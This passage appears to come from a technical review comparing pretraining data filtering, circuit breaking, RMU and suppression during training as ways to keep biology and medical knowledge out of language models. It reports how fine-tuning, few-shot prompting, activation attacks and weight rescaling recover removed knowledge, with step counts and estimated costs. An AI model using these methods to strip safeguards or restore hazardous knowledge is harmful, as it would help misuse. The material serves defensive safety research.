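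Combining the methods also helped against some other attacks. In a few-shot attack, the prompt includes 16 sample questions with their answers. Filtered models resisted this attack less well than circuit-broken ones, but adding circuit breaking to the filtered models eliminated the difference. Adding it also made them more resistant to the attack on activations. The combination was at best slightly better than filtering alone against fine-tuning. Filtering alone did better on average than circuit breaking against an automated search for a prefix that brings out correct answers to many questions.

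Adding plain circuit breaking to the strongly filtered model lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 43.2% to 39.5%, and its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, from 55.9% to 48.0%. EleutherAI reported a much smaller loss on MMLU and none on HellaSwag when the circuit breaking included LAT.

### The price of an attack

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning. Anyone who can run 100 steps already has the hardware, code and skill to run thousands, and the extra computing costs little. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. WMDP's developers reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, so the team infers that suitable attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take considerable expert time. Truly hazardous texts, for which the WMDP data is a proxy, might be even harder to obtain.

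The $200,000 is a loose guide, because it includes the cost of writing the test questions, and the biology papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. An attacker might also find suitable texts automatically, as the filters did. The ICLR conference version of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea. The team fine-tuned the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on the 80,000 documents from the annealing data that the classifier had rated most likely to contain the unwanted knowledge. After 150 million tokens, these documents had raised WMDP-Bio scores less than the same amount of text from the expert-chosen papers, especially on the cloze set.

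That supports the view that careful selection makes attack data more effective. But the WMDP papers had an unusual advantage because the test questions came from them. O'Brien and colleagues expect the gap to narrow for an attacker who has everything the filters removed. They also say nobody yet understands well how the effort spent on a dataset relates to the damage it can do.

### Small models and a single subject

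The unfiltered model had limited knowledge to begin with. The team stopped training it once it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio, and it scored 43% on the robust set, compared with 65% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None of the team's models had chat training, so they don't follow instructions and often repeat themselves. The study therefore couldn't measure whether any of them could give useful help with a biology task, and all the biology results come from four-choice proxy questions.

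The blocklist used for filtering also came from the same collection of papers as the attack texts and the test questions. In practice, a developer would rarely have such a precise description of what to remove. The benefit may not extend to other kinds of content either. In a side experiment, models trained on data filtered for toxic text showed no consistent protection against fine-tuning.

A reader of O'Brien's post objected that a sufficiently capable model could work out the facts filtered out of its training data from general science, and that preventing this would mean removing the reasoning that makes the model useful. Models of the size used in the experiment are too weak to test this objection.

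The attacks set only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could recover. O'Brien and colleagues tuned the attacks to be as strong as possible, but think other methods would probably do better. EleutherAI released 18 models from the project and invited other researchers to look for such methods.

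## How far the advantage of data filtering holds

The proposed reason for filtering's advantage is that an attacker has to teach the model facts it never learned, whereas a circuit-broken model has already learned them and the attacker only has to expose them again. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that earlier safeguards failed partly because developers added them only after training.

Most later studies find that filtered models take longer to recover than suppressed ones. But the gap varies widely, and some results suggest that the speed of recovery depends on more than the knowledge stored in a model.

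### Tokens needed to match an unfiltered model

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They tested document filtering, which drops every page that a classifier labels medical, and two ways of filtering individual tokens. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens on the page but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

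The attack consisted of fine-tuning each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the model treated with RMU, the one trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with token removal needed 13 times as many. The RMU model started with a much higher loss than the filtered models, but its loss fell steeply almost at once, as expected from re-exposure.

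Even so, a factor of 1.5 is far below the "order of magnitude" that Deep Ignorance claims for document filtering. The choice of safeguard may explain part of the difference. RMU is related to circuit breaking but is a different method, and it resisted tampering somewhat better in Che and colleagues' tests. A model protected by circuit breaking might therefore have recovered even faster than the RMU model did here.

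The two studies also measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models still answered fewer factual questions correctly after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Rathi and Radford measured how soon a model could predict medical prose. Much of that task depends on vocabulary and phrasing, which a model can pick up without learning much medicine, so prediction loss probably recovers sooner than factual accuracy.

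Medicine is a broad subject that appears across the web, and the document filter left much of it in the training data. Before any fine-tuning, the document-filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. With token removal, the equivalent unfiltered model used less than a seven-thousandth. The document-filtered model therefore had much less to relearn than the token-filtered one. Deep Ignorance targeted a narrower field, with filters that deliberately removed too much.

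Finally, Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that let each model recover in the fewest steps, whereas the main Deep Ignorance attack used one learning rate throughout. If that rate suited the filtered models poorly, they would have looked more resistant than they were. Neither study varied these four things one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger gap in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Regaining the unfiltered model's loss on biology took 13 million tokens after RMU but 85 to 92 million after filtering. The paper's own method, SGTM, confines what the model learns about a subject to a dedicated set of weights and then sets those weights to zero. Undoing SGTM took 92 million tokens, the same as for the stricter of the two filters tested.

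### Suppression during training

A developer may be able to make relearning slower still. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, kept medicine as the subject and trained models of 113 million to about one billion parameters. They removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of all tokens, and used the most medical part of that material as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps came one step of gradient ascent, which changes the weights so that the model predicts medical text worse. In simplified notation:

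ordinary step: θ → θ − η∇ℓ(remaining text)

suppression step: θ → θ + cη∇ℓ(medical text)

Here θ stands for the weights, η for the learning rate and ∇ℓ for the gradient of the prediction loss. The constant c sets the strength of the suppression and was 5 for the three smaller models and 3 for the largest.

The table shows how many PubMed tokens, in millions, each model needed to match the unfiltered model's loss on PubMed text. In this study, RMU was applied on top of document filtering.

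| Parameters | Document filtering | Token removal | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Compared with filtering alone, suppression during training more than doubled the fine-tuning needed at every model size and multiplied it by 20 at the largest. It did little harm to general ability. The largest model's loss on ordinary web text rose by only 0.01, although the harm was greater in biology, the closest subject.

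This fits poorly with the simplest version of the relearning explanation. If missing facts were the only obstacle, a model never trained on medicine should be about the hardest to teach, yet the suppressed models were much harder. How training has arranged the weights seems to matter too. Glarou and Jaggi leave open why suppression works and suggest comparing the models' internal representations. Timing also appears to matter, because adding RMU to a filtered model after its training was finished increased the fine-tuning needed by less than half.

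The largest document-filtered model matched the unfiltered one's PubMed loss after only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. It can't have learned much medicine from so little text, which supports the suspicion that PubMed loss largely measures how quickly a model adapts to the style of the papers. Glarou and Jaggi also tracked the models' loss on medical questions during a longer attack. By the end, the suppressed models were still worse than the document-filtered ones but no worse than those trained with token removal. No method kept a model's PubMed loss above the unfiltered model's for the whole attack.

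### Recovery in protein models

Filtered models also recovered in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). Protein language models learn from amino acid sequences, much as chatbots learn from text. The study trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data, then tested how well they predicted hidden parts of viral proteins and the effects of mutations. These tests are proxies and do not measure the ability to cause harm.

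Filtering damaged viral predictions more in larger models and hardly changed predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored almost all of the lost performance at every size. For predicting hidden parts of proteins, full recovery took up to 0.44 exaFLOPs (0.44 × 10¹⁸ calculations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion, where the computing time costs $47 to $79.

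Larger models needed more tokens to recover, contrary to what Maiwald and colleagues had expected. The larger models improved faster with each step, but filtering had also left them further behind, and the second effect was stronger. This fits the relearning explanation well, since the attacker had to teach a model more when the filter had kept it from learning more. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend for medical text, with larger models recovering after a smaller share of their original training data. The results may differ partly because the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

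The cost was low partly because the data was easy to get. Most relevant protein sequences are public, and Maiwald and colleagues did not count the cost of finding and preparing them. O'Brien and colleagues expect this work to be the main obstacle with language models.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100, given a suitable dataset. They base this on about ten GPU-hours for one run of the 305-million-token attack. But the filtered models were still well below the unfiltered baseline when that attack ended, so the estimate covers only the attack, not a full recovery.

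### The same model with different weights

The most direct challenge to filtering comes from *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), which proves that removing information from a model can't guarantee that an attacker will need many steps to put it back.

One of their examples has a single weight, a. The input x is either 1 or −1, the correct answer is x itself, and the model's output is ax. Suppose the developer releases the model with a = 0. The output is then always 0, which reveals nothing about the answer. The loss is

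ℓ(a) = ½(a − 1)²

and its gradient at a = 0 is −1. One training step with a learning rate of 1 gives

a = 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1

and every answer is now correct. The released model contained no information about the answer, but it learned the task in one step because the input already held everything it needed.

A language model is far more complicated, but it too can have the same outputs and learn at different speeds. Its attention layers, which control how much each token draws on the others, multiply two vectors called a query and a key. If someone multiplies all the weights that produce queries by a number α and divides all those that produce keys by α, the product stays the same:

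(αq) · (k/α) = q · k

Multiplying a model's query weights by α and dividing its key weights by α leaves its outputs unchanged but alters how it responds to fine-tuning. If a query weight w is stored as αw, its gradient is α times smaller than before, and a change to the stored number produces a change α times smaller in w. With plain gradient descent, the rescaling therefore amounts to changing the attack's settings, because it divides the effective learning rate for the query weights by α² and multiplies the rate for the key weights by α².

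Rosati and colleagues tried this on the unfiltered and strongly filtered Deep Ignorance models. They fine-tuned all the weights on 1,172 questions from WMDP-Bio, which tests only harmless proxy knowledge. Each run took 293 steps, with four questions per step. They held out 100 questions for testing and ran each attack three times, changing only the order of the training questions. The table gives the median number of steps before a model first scored 60% on the training questions, and the average final scores.

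| Model | Steps to 60% | Final score, training questions | Final score, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Strong filter, original weights | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rescaled | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

With the original weights, the unfiltered model learned faster than the filtered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model did not change its outputs before the attack, but the model then took longer to reach 60% than the filtered model with its original weights. Rescaling the filtered model made it learn faster, and it nearly matched the original unfiltered model on the training questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the Deep Ignorance results "are simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model".

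That claim goes further than the experiment supports. The attack used plain gradient descent at a single learning rate, in three runs of fewer than 300 steps. The main Deep Ignorance attack ran for up to 10,000 steps, half of the time with LoRA. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat that attack on the rescaled models, or test them against LoRA or an optimiser that adapts its step sizes. They note that other optimisers need their own analysis, and that rescaling can leave training unchanged if the attack doesn't modify the rescaled weights.

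"Recovery" is also an odd word for the unfiltered model, which had lost nothing. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, it scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio test before any attack, so it had to learn something new to reach 60%. The rescaled version finished at 42.7% on the held-back questions, apparently below where it started. The drop isn't certain, because there were only 100 questions and the two studies may have scored answers differently, but it looks more like damage from badly chosen training settings than resistance.

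The rise in the filtered model's score is potentially more serious. The model scored 39.9% on the full test before any attack and 54.0% on the held-back questions after rescaling and fine-tuning, slightly above the unfiltered model's starting point. However, the full test contains clues to the right answers, and training on more than a thousand of its questions could teach a model to exploit them. Rosati and colleagues do not report results for the two cleaned-up versions of the test, which would help to distinguish use of these clues from real gains in biology knowledge.

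An attacker would also choose whichever version of a model learns fastest. By the paper's reasoning, the fair comparison is therefore between the fastest-learning versions of the filtered and unfiltered models. The experiment tried one rescaling of each model, and rescaling the unfiltered model slowed its learning. A developer couldn't use that slowdown as a safeguard, because an attacker could reverse the rescaling in a single pass over the weights.

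The original Deep Ignorance measurements therefore stand, and so does the comparison with circuit breaking, because the new experiment included no circuit-broken model. But it is no longer safe to assume that the size of the gap reflects missing knowledge alone, or that the gap would hold against every attack of similar length. Rosati and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in the passage quoted above, and present the result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering.

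They found a larger effect in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. They trained it to classify news articles by category, then suppressed its ability to tell two of the categories apart. As in *DETER*, the suppressed model took longer to learn the distinction than a model that had never been trained on the task (252 steps on average, compared with 75), although the untrained model was also much worse at the other categories. In one paired run, though, rescaling the weights cut the recovery from 280 steps to 25. Glarou and Jaggi did not test whether the resistance they built into their models would survive rescaling.

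### Knowledge and propensity

All these experiments concern knowledge, which O'Brien and colleagues distinguish from propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text or comply with harmful requests. Knowledge of a scientific subject is precise, and a model gets it from a small part of its training data, so a filter can remove the source. A propensity doesn't depend on particular facts, and a model that can write fluently and follow instructions already has most of what it needs to comply with a harmful request. A few examples may be enough to bring that behaviour out.

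Other researchers had found that removing toxic text from training data could make models less safe. Maini and colleagues, who trained models with such text removed, suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this applies when filtering targets a model's propensities, but not when it targets knowledge.

An experiment by Rathi and Radford also supports this. They trained their 1.8-billion-parameter models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily tell words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Toxic text lacks this signal because its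 words also appear in harmless contexts.

O'Brien and colleagues tested propensities in an appendix, using two chat models of 1.7 billion parameters from Maini and colleagues. One was trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They also made versions with circuit breaking, with and without LAT. They attacked all the models with prompts, changes to the activations, and both full and LoRA fine-tuning for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests and answers. A language model then graded the answers to 250 other requests for compliance and usefulness.

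Models trained on filtered data were only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on average, and they were much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. Circuit breaking, however, was "effective" both with and without latent adversarial training (LAT).

If that verdict covers the fine-tuning attacks, circuit breaking did much better here than in other tests, which needed far fewer than 1,218 steps to undo it. But neither the discussion of the results nor the figure's caption separates the verdict by attack, so it may reflect only resistance to prompts, which was already known. The test also favoured the defence, because the circuit breakers were trained on the same collection of harmful requests used for the attacks and the test questions. The models were small, and O'Brien and colleagues warn against assuming that the findings apply to large ones. In TamperBench,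 tampering undid the safeguards of the circuit-broken Llama-3-8B, as it did those of every other model.
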